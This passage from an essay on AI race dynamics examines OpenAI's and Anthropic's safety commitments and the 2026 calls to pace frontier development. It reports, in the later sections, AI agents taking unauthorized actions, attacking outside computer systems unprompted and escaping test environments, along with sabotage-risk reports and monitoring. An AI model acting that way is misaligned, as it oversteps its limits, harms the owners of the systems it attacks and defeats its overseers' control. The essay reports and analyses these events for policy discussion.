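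The case that individual leaders mattered is stronger on the American side. The United States was under much less economic strain than the Soviet Union, and Weinberger and most of Reagan's other advisers were far less willing than he was to trust Gorbachev. A different president might well have missed the chance to make a deal. But Reagan was not necessarily more altruistic than his advisers. They disagreed with him about whether Gorbachev was sincere and whether nuclear weapons kept the peace, and a person could oppose abolishing the weapons out of concern for humanity. A gentler president would not necessarily have done better, either. Leffler argues that Reagan's reputation for toughness gave him the political support to make a deal, and that his Democratic opponents would have found that support hard to get.

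### How far the comparison with AI holds

Rotblat's case is probably a better guide to the AI race than Reagan and Gorbachev's. An AI researcher who leaves a large company is also one of many, and the company can usually continue without them. But a researcher who resigns today can often explain why in public, so others at least have the chance to follow.

Reagan and Gorbachev needed fewer parties to agree than people trying to defuse the AI race would. Together they controlled almost all the missiles in question, but West Germany owned some Pershing missiles that carried American warheads. Their status was a sticking point in the treaty until Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap them. The AI race involves several American companies, their Chinese rivals and both governments, and any one of them could keep it going.

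Private companies also face a different economic pressure. Missiles cost the Soviet Union money and earned it nothing, so concern about money pushed Soviet hardliners towards restraint, and an agreement to stop building missiles was a relief. AI companies sell what they develop, so they have a financial reason to continue, since a company that slows down risks losing customers and investors to its rivals.

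Inspectors can count missiles and watch the other side destroy them. Large data centres are visible too, but outsiders cannot tell what a company is training in them or how carefully it is testing the results. Researchers can also make an AI system more capable by improving its software, without any new construction. An agreement to slow AI would therefore have to specify what research a laboratory may do. Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on what laboratory research to allow for SDI, even though both wanted the deal.

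## AI companies founded to make AI safe

Joseph Rotblat joined the atomic bomb project because he feared that someone worse would get the bomb first. The founders of several AI companies have given a similar reason for building advanced AI. They said they were unusually concerned for humanity, and then worked under roughly the same pressure as the rest of the industry, so their record is the closest thing the AI race has to a test of whether better motives would help.

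### Reasons for joining the race

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first" (quoted in Tom's Hardware). Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. That December Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit. OpenAI (2015) said that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that could put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

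Altman assumed, as Tan does in his model, that somebody would deploy AI regardless of what he did. But the founders' reasoning only partly fits the saviour premium, the extra reason to go first that people have when they think their rivals are less safe. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was afraid of what DeepMind would do with an AI that worked as intended, which Armstrong and colleagues would call enmity. Musk has also said that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not take AI safety seriously enough, and this worry does fit the saviour premium. An attempt to calm the race would have to treat the two worries differently. Google could have eased concerns about its safety work by letting outsiders inspect it, but it could have eased fears of dictatorship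 only by sharing control.

The founders did not entirely trust one another either. In 2017 emails released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected to giving Musk enough control to become a dictator if he chose. They told Altman that "we don't understand your cost function" and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Rival companies had little chance of understanding Altman's motives if people who worked with him every day could not.

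They also needed a great deal of money. Fortune (2024) reported that, according to OpenAI's leaders, Musk tried to make OpenAI part of his car company Tesla, which he thought was the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google". OpenAI had started as a nonprofit that promised to be free from any need for financial returns, but within a few years its founders were arguing about which business should fund it.

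In 2021 a group of researchers left OpenAI after a dispute with its leaders and founded Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), they did so because AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution and "we aren't confident it will go well". That explains their worry but not why another company would help. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the statement, Matuschak objected that it didn't discuss anyone's incentives, although the founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate.

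Anthropic later supplied the missing step in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), arguing that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is close to the saviour premium, except that Anthropic also values being near the front because it thinks it can do useful research there.

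In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In July, he launched his own AI company, xAI. Hagy (2023) wrote that Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and added, "That's why the two are racing against each other". Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, to keep commercial pressure from interfering. DeepMind is the exception, because its founders had no leading rival to forestall when they set out in 2010 to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.

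Four groups of founders in turn decided that they could not leave making AI safe to the existing companies, and each added a competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams raise the risk of disaster when teams know each other's capabilities. A newcomer would then have to lower the risk in some other way to offset what it added by joining.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. The company promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

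This is an unusual promise for a company to make, because keeping it means letting a rival win. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough to qualify. In Tan's model, a state that thinks its rival is safer already waits longer before deploying. The promise therefore applies only when OpenAI's leaders see no need to race to protect the world from a careless rival, and it leaves them free to race against anyone they distrust. They wrote in the same document that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not be enough.

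OpenAI tried to align its own incentives with a good outcome rather than rely on good intentions alone. Its later post on planning for AGI listed the promise and a cap on shareholders' returns as ways to do this. The cap was meant to keep the company from being tempted to chase unlimited profit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". OpenAI abandoned the cap when it restructured in 2025.

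The board was another safeguard. In emails that OpenAI has published, Altman told Musk in November 2015 that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. In November 2023, Sutskever and three other directors dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and he was back within days. The directors had not accused him of releasing anything unsafe, so this was not quite the situation the bylaws were meant for, but it showed that a charity's board could not easily hold out against employees and an investor with a great deal at stake.

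Altman (2026) set out OpenAI's principles again in April 2026, in *Our principles*, but left out the 2018 Charter's promise to stop and assist. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which commits the company to much less. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company has not formally withdrawn the promise, and Altman did not explain how the two documents fit together.

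Nobody has publicly invoked the clause, though someone could have. Amodei estimated in his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that one or two more years of the existing trend would probably bring AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If OpenAI's leaders believed Anthropic was that close and thought it was careful, they would have to ask whether the clause applied, though they could answer that they expected to build such AI first.

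Some critics point to changes in OpenAI's mission statement. In 2024, OpenAI cut the statement to a single sentence about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connects the loss of the word "safely" with the company's restructuring as a for-profit. OpenAI's launch announcement has also changed. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, both quoted OpenAI as wanting to distribute AI as broadly "as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website omits "safely" from that phrase but still carries the 2015 date.

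None of this is strong evidence about motives, because lawyers and web editors change wording for many reasons and Altman's 2026 principles discuss safety at length. In those principles, he also wrote that OpenAI had once been nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, and that this was "a misplaced worry". People who have overestimated one danger may take the next one less seriously without caring any less about humanity.

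### Anthropic's conditional promises

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping people to make biological weapons, and matched each to a set of safeguards. Until 2026, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

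The changes since then, with the reasons Anthropic gave, are as follows.

| Date | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three | Frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the present one | Thresholds do not come in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Theft by the few able staff would add little to the risks in question |
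| February 2026 | No more commitment to pause; the strictest safeguards become recommendations to the whole industry | One company cannot control the total risk |
| April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic remains free to pause | Clarification |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy always had an exception for competitors, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

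Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the February rewrite. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model was dangerous, so it could not persuade other companies or governments to act. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards that its policy implied were also beyond any single company, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Semafor reported that an executive put the competitive reason more bluntly to TIME, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

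Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised stronger ones under certain conditions. If it has a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate the work of large research teams, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model likewise uses its lead to take precautions. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will match them, delaying if necessary, but one careless competitor would release it from this promise.

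These are the promises of a conditional cooperator. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if rivals lacked them, and now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do or if it is clearly ahead. If Anthropic had full knowledge of its rivals, it would adopt much the same safeguards under either rule. But it expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the conditions apply. In those cases, the old rule required it to keep the strict safeguards, while the new one lets it continue with the weaker ones. If every company adopted the new rule, they could all be willing to slow down but keep going because each was waiting for proof that the others had slowed.

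The timing of the new policy looks suspicious. According to its updates page, Anthropic decided on 10 February 2026 that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said it was getting harder to be confident of this. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped that threshold and kept a higher one. On the day of its decision, however, Anthropic also published a report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5.

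Williams and Freund are more charitable. In their account, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model was dangerous, since admitting it could have forced a pause. They think Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, invoked its exception and argued that it was adding little risk, or dropped the promise openly. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They concede that a real pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have moved governments to act. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had simply broken its word.

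The main question is whether one company pausing alone would do any good. If danger comes mainly from whoever deploys first, as in Tan's model, a careful company that pauses leaves the decision to somebody else. If every company's research adds to the danger, as in Gan's model, pausing removes some risk even when nobody follows. Anthropic's policy is based on something closer to Tan's view, though the company acknowledges it has not yet faced the situation the policy describes.

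Other companies have included similar conditions in their safety frameworks. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the safety measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

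### Staff who resigned or lost their jobs

Tan notes that several prominent safety researchers resigned from leading AI companies in 2024, complaining that release dates were taking precedence over safety. They included members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, made this complaint publicly and then joined Anthropic. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

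Resignations like these can make a company care less about safety even if nobody in it changes their mind, because the people who leave are those who care most. To outsiders, it could look as if the staff's motives had worsened. Unlike Rotblat, who took his expertise out of nuclear weapons work, Leike stayed in his field, but his move also strengthened one of OpenAI's competitors.

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the Superalignment team, reportedly for leaking information. In June he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he had shared a document about safety planning with three outside researchers for comment, after checking it for sensitive material. He also said a major reason for his dismissal was a memo he had shared with board members, which warned that the company's security was too weak. OpenAI replied that the concerns he raised did not lead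 to his departure.

The dispute matters for the race whichever account is right. Fudenberg and Koh's proposal for pacing relies on outside evaluators such as METR to tell rivals what a company is doing. Evaluators will learn less if the employees who know most think they could be fired for talking to outsiders.

### Outcompeted, or never so different?

Anthropic kept the safeguards it could afford and gave up its commitment to the ones it could not. This pattern doesn't show whether its founders were sincere. They may have meant what they said and yielded to incentives, but a company that cared only about profit would also keep cheap safeguards, to please customers and regulators, and drop expensive ones.

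The similarity between companies is better evidence. Google is a large public company that was not founded to make AI safe, yet Google DeepMind made its safeguards depend on what other developers did, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. People with different histories reached the same position under the same pressure, much as Soviet hardliners and reformers did over military spending. This supports the structural explanation, though less strongly because the companies had been reading each other's policies.

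Support for binding rules may be better evidence of motives. Anthropic backed laws in California and New York that require AI companies to disclose their safety procedures. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei went further, asking for mandatory outside testing of powerful models, with the government able to block a release. A developer that wants to be careful but fears its rivals should want such a law, since it would restrain the rivals too. Williams and Freund had complained earlier in the year that Anthropic's lobbying fell short of what its own argument called for. A cynic could reply that big companies often welcome rules they can meet more easily than newcomers can. Campaigning for a rule that burdened Anthropic more than its rivals would be stronger evidence.

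Another reading is that concern for humanity faded, or was never the main motive. The early emails suggest that the founders didn't invent this concern to promote the company, since Altman and Musk were worrying about AI in private in 2015, before OpenAI had anything to sell. But the emails also show ambition and distrust, and the founders may not have been able to separate their motives. A founder who sincerely overrates his own carefulness also behaves the same way as one who only wants to win. In Tan's model, even a small imagined advantage in safety can lead a state to deploy first.

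The clearest evidence of a company's motives would be what it does when competitive pressure eases. Anthropic has promised that if it has a clear lead, it will use it for safety. If it then delayed development at real cost, that would be hard to explain by profit, whereas if it carried on, it could not easily blame competition. Unfortunately, Anthropic itself judges whether it is ahead. Records of internal decisions would also help, especially decisions about expensive safeguards that nobody outside would have missed.

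### Has the race been safer for having them?

A third possibility, according to Anthropic, is that careful companies can improve a race by taking part in it. Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies copied Anthropic's use of classifiers, programs that detect and block requests for help with biological weapons. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks, and note that the frameworks provided a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

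In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach objects that other companies' similar frameworks do not prove Anthropic's influence, because all the companies faced the same regulatory pressure. The objection has some merit, because governments obtained promises from 16 companies to publish such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and METR, which had helped devise the idea, was recommending it to the industry. Anthropic has stronger evidence that its policy changed its own conduct. It says the policy made staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and it credits this with better classifiers.

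A race to the top also has limits. Anthropic has promised to try to match any competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but not necessarily to delay a model for it. Good, inexpensive safeguards should spread this way, but slowing down is expensive. A selfish company would restrain itself regardless of what its rival did only if a reputation for care brought in more business than racing.

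These companies may have sped up the race, which would count against any gains. Google had built a chatbot, LaMDA, but had not released it to the public. OpenAI, which was founded so that Google would not develop advanced AI first, released ChatGPT in November 2022. This gave Google a reason to hurry, and it announced a rival product, Bard, about two months later. Somebody else might have released a similar chatbot a little later, and nobody can observe how the race would have gone without OpenAI and Anthropic.

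Researchers could still narrow the uncertainty by checking whether rivals adopted particular safeguards soon after Anthropic showed that they worked, and before any government asked for them. Google's internal discussions about LaMDA would show how much ChatGPT changed its plans. Yet even a complete history might not settle whether the world is better off for having these companies. Without OpenAI, DeepMind might have kept a long lead, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a leader who is far enough ahead takes full precautions. Someone who mainly fears an accident would consider that race safer. But Musk and Altman feared such a lead because it would have left one company in control.

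## The 2026 attempt to slow frontier AI development

Careful companies had an excuse for carrying on because they could not tell whether their rivals would slow down with them. That excuse became weaker in the summer and autumn of 2026, when first the staff and then the heads of the leading American companies said publicly that work on the most capable AI systems, the "frontier", should go more slowly. The rewards for being first did not shrink, so the following months give some idea of how far openly shared concern can slow a race by itself.

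### The staff and the chief executives

AI staff acted first, with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and Willison later gave the number as 1,324. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, so that the option would exist if the world needed it, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

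Senior figures signed as well as junior researchers. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei, several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. According to Axios, Altman told reporters the next day that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down, and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that the industry might need some way to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A lack of common knowledge can keep players in an assurance game from cooperating.

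However, signing such a request is weak evidence of anyone's motives. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, two entirely selfish developers prefer joint restraint to joint racing, so both would sign a petition for a rule that bound them equally. Two altruists would sign it too. The selfish and altruistic developers would act differently only before there was a rule.

On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety published a letter calling on the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. They wrote that coordinated slowing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

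Eight days later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* why he now wanted to slow down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Second, there had been security incidents in which AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. The worst was at OpenAI, but Amodei thought every company should act as if it had happened to them.

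Amodei said his concern about AI was not new. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers they now worry about. He argued that an extra year or two of research with current models could greatly reduce the risk. He had revised his estimates of the danger and of how much extra time would help, which was enough to change his position on slowing down.

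His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, because it was the only one a single company could take.

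Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably within days. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also endorsed a slower pace. The leaders of four rival companies had now said much the same thing in public. If the only obstacle had been that they didn't know one another's views, these statements should have nearly removed it.

### The White House and antitrust law

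The US government responded with an agreement that relies almost entirely on good intentions. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, which Trump called "morally binding".

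Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as a success, saying the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

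A morally binding accord is a fair test of the motivational explanation, because only conscience could make a company keep it. The accord doesn't change the payoffs, so a company that cuts corners on its audits gains as much as before and loses only its reputation, if anyone finds out. The accord also barely addresses the speed of development, which the staff and chief executives had asked for help with.

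An agreement between the companies to slow down might be illegal, because competitors who agree to hold back a product look like a cartel, and American antitrust law is strict about cartels. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) quotes Anthropic's call for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Amodei wrote that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support. Leading AI companies already face an antitrust suit over an alleged agreement to slow down.

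Good motives are a poor defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose code of ethics stopped members from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied, in effect, that Congress had chosen competition and an industry could not override that choice because it thought competition unsafe. An agreement among AI companies to train more slowly would differ in many ways, and a court might rule differently. But the companies cannot count on that, so even leaders who trusted each other completely would have a reason not to write anything down.

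Asking the government for a rule is much safer, because American law generally protects competitors who lobby together. That may be one reason the July statement was a request to Washington rather than a pact. The companies could then get a legal slowdown only from the government, and the president had vowed on the morning of the accord not to "stifle" the technology.

### What the companies held back

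Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic did slow some of their own work.

| When | Company | What it held back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | Anthropic | Some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Unauthorised actions by its own agents |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest reinforcement-learning run and some other frontier work | A security incident involving its own agents |
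| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | Another escape from a test environment |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | A higher standard of safety; no incident |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Pretraining is the earlier stage, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text.

According to Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, OpenAI's August run was still on hold on 21 August while the company studied what Altman called "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI said that its expanded monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored work. It later said that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

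Anthropic disclosed its own summer pauses on 31 August. It had stopped using higher-risk training environments for several weeks and had by then resumed most of that training, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work.

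The first three pauses in the table are weak evidence about the companies' motives, because a purely selfish company might also have paused long enough to repair its test environments. A company whose agents break into other people's systems faces lawsuits, regulators and nervous customers, and it cannot sell a product it cannot control. In the terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger fell on the firm itself, which gave it a selfish reason to wait. Steven Adler, who welcomed the pauses, told Fortune that the companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

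The November delay is better evidence. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve the security of its model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and its alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance the frontier to safety and security work. According to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

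Six weeks is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei had said would make a great difference, but he called it very substantial in this race. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company, and 12 to 23 per cent of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models.

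Like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, Anthropic gave up part of its lead to take precautions. Greater concern may explain why it gave up any, but the size of the lead limits how much it can give up, and a kinder chief executive would face the same limit.

Anthropic also adopted a rule at the same time that it will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones (Gangwar 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). The rule has little effect today, since it would lengthen a six-month generation by about 8 per cent. It would matter much more if recursive self-improvement took off. If AI systems could build a successor in two weeks, the wait would halve the pace, and however fast the research became, there could be no more than 26 generations a year. Anthropic may therefore have to give up far more speed later than it does now, and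 it would then be much more tempted to drop the rule.

### What carried on

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after Heath reported that the company's largest training run was on hold. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the model made major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had already finished training Astra and the pause applied to later models, so the release did not strictly contradict the pause, but it gave rivals a new reason to hurry.

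On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. Trump backed building more data centres alongside the accord, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least 30 billion dollars from private investors at a valuation of about 1.4 trillion dollars. On 19 November, Anthropic raised 81 billion dollars in the largest initial public offering on record, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

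Pauses like these are temporary, and the money still goes into computing capacity that will outlast them. A company that delays a training run for six weeks can use its computers for other work and start the run in January with more of them. Slowing down would also mean giving up some of the growth that investors paid for when they bought part of the company.

One report from September does favour the motivational explanation. According to a *New York Times* article cited by Basu, OpenAI's executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began to hack outside systems. If that is right, people under the same commercial pressure disagreed about how much care to take, and those with the power to decide chose to take less. Different executives might have listened, but the report does not show whether they would have needed to care more or to believe the warnings.

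### Evaluators, thresholds and who would check

According to the July statement, the world lacked the tools to pace AI development. By December, one of those tools, outside access, was partly in place. The White House accord had called for outside evaluators, and Anthropic had begun working with evaluators embedded in the company, as Amodei had promised in September.

These evaluators provide some of the monitoring that firms need in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But their main job is to check a company's safety practices, and companies have the strongest commercial reason to keep secret what rivals would most want to know, such as how capable the next model is and when training will begin. The accord is also voluntary, so Anthropic's rivals don't have to give evaluators the same access.

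On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed the beginnings of a common limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that it is imperative both to keep building smarter AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future.

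They want to measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower scores being better. Pachocki had proposed the idea a week earlier and published OpenAI's scores. A number is easier to agree on than a description of dangerous abilities.

Perplexity would be an awkward basis for a treaty between companies, though. A score depends on the text the model predicts, so companies would first have to agree on a shared test. Perplexity also mainly measures what a model learned in pretraining, while much of what makes an agent capable, and some of what made agents misbehave in the summer, comes from later reinforcement learning.

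Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal leaves out the parts that would change the payoffs: where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, and what would happen to one that did not. OpenAI itself gives the structural explanation when it says that shared rules are necessary so that cautious companies are not left behind.

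Amodei's second essay calls for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Testing would be mandatory, as he had already proposed. The law would also block the training or deployment of any model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

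Amodei also says that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness, and that federal rules should mostly set a minimum that states can add to. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees on both points. Tan also proposes liability as a remedy, though no court could collect damages after the worst catastrophes. Amodei himself says that liability is not enough.

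A proposal like this is better evidence of concern than a signature, because its author would have to obey it if it were adopted. It is still only a proposal. As of early December, no American law limits how fast a company can develop AI, and any limits on the companies that asked for them are voluntary.

### China

None of this binds Chinese companies, and China's first public reaction to the chief executives' calls was hostile. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, published on 14 September, reports that China called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

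Amodei's third step combines coordination with China on safety with "holding the line on export controls", the American restrictions that keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. He also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". To Beijing, this could look like an offer to slow down together as long as America stays ahead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard will join a pause only if it considers a catastrophe far worse than the frontrunner does. An agreement that kept the gap in place would give it even less reason to join.

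Governments have made a little progress. When Xi Jinping visited the United States in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei applauded these steps. A hotline can keep an accident from becoming a crisis and give the two governments some practice in sharing unwelcome information, but it does not slow AI development.

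American researchers disagree about how much the United States can do without China's cooperation. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways of holding China back. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says he thinks this badly underestimates the problem. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project believe that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. They would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

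The two plans rest on different estimates of how long safety research needs. If a year or two is enough, American companies could do most of it before China catches up, and better-motivated leaders at a few companies could make a large difference. If it takes ten years, their motives matter much less, because no lead would last that long and a deal with China would be necessary. Nobody can yet show which estimate is right. Lifland's plan has one advantage as a test, since a real pause would convince Beijing much more than an essay would.

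### Are they sincere?

Sceptics think AI companies are calling for a slowdown because it would suit them. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race to the bottom makes the risks worse. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a 30-trillion-dollar market. A rule that slows all companies equally preserves their relative positions. Amodei presents this as a benefit, writing that coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

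This explains Anthropic's position better than the others'. By Karpf's account, OpenAI was losing to Anthropic, and a company that is behind should not want to lock in the current ranking. Altman and Musk might still gain from rules that kept newcomers out. OpenAI may also have expected to slow down anyway after a summer of incidents, and wanted its competitors to do the same. Or Altman and Musk may have sincerely wanted a slowdown.

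Karpf argues that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, the industry should not be trusted to regulate itself. Amodei's proposed law would also take some of these decisions away from companies, so the two are not very far apart on this point. They disagree more about who should write the rules.

The share offerings are mixed evidence on whether market pressure prevents caution. Heath pointed out in August that if OpenAI had paused its largest run as a listed company, the market would probably have reacted strongly, and wondered what would make Anthropic slow down so close to its own offering. OpenAI postponed its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Altman evidently thought that public shareholders would make caution harder, and he was in a position to know. Anthropic went ahead with its listing, after warning investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose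 "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and announced the delay eleven days after the listing. It had already raised the money by then, but it still risked annoying its new shareholders when it could have kept quiet.

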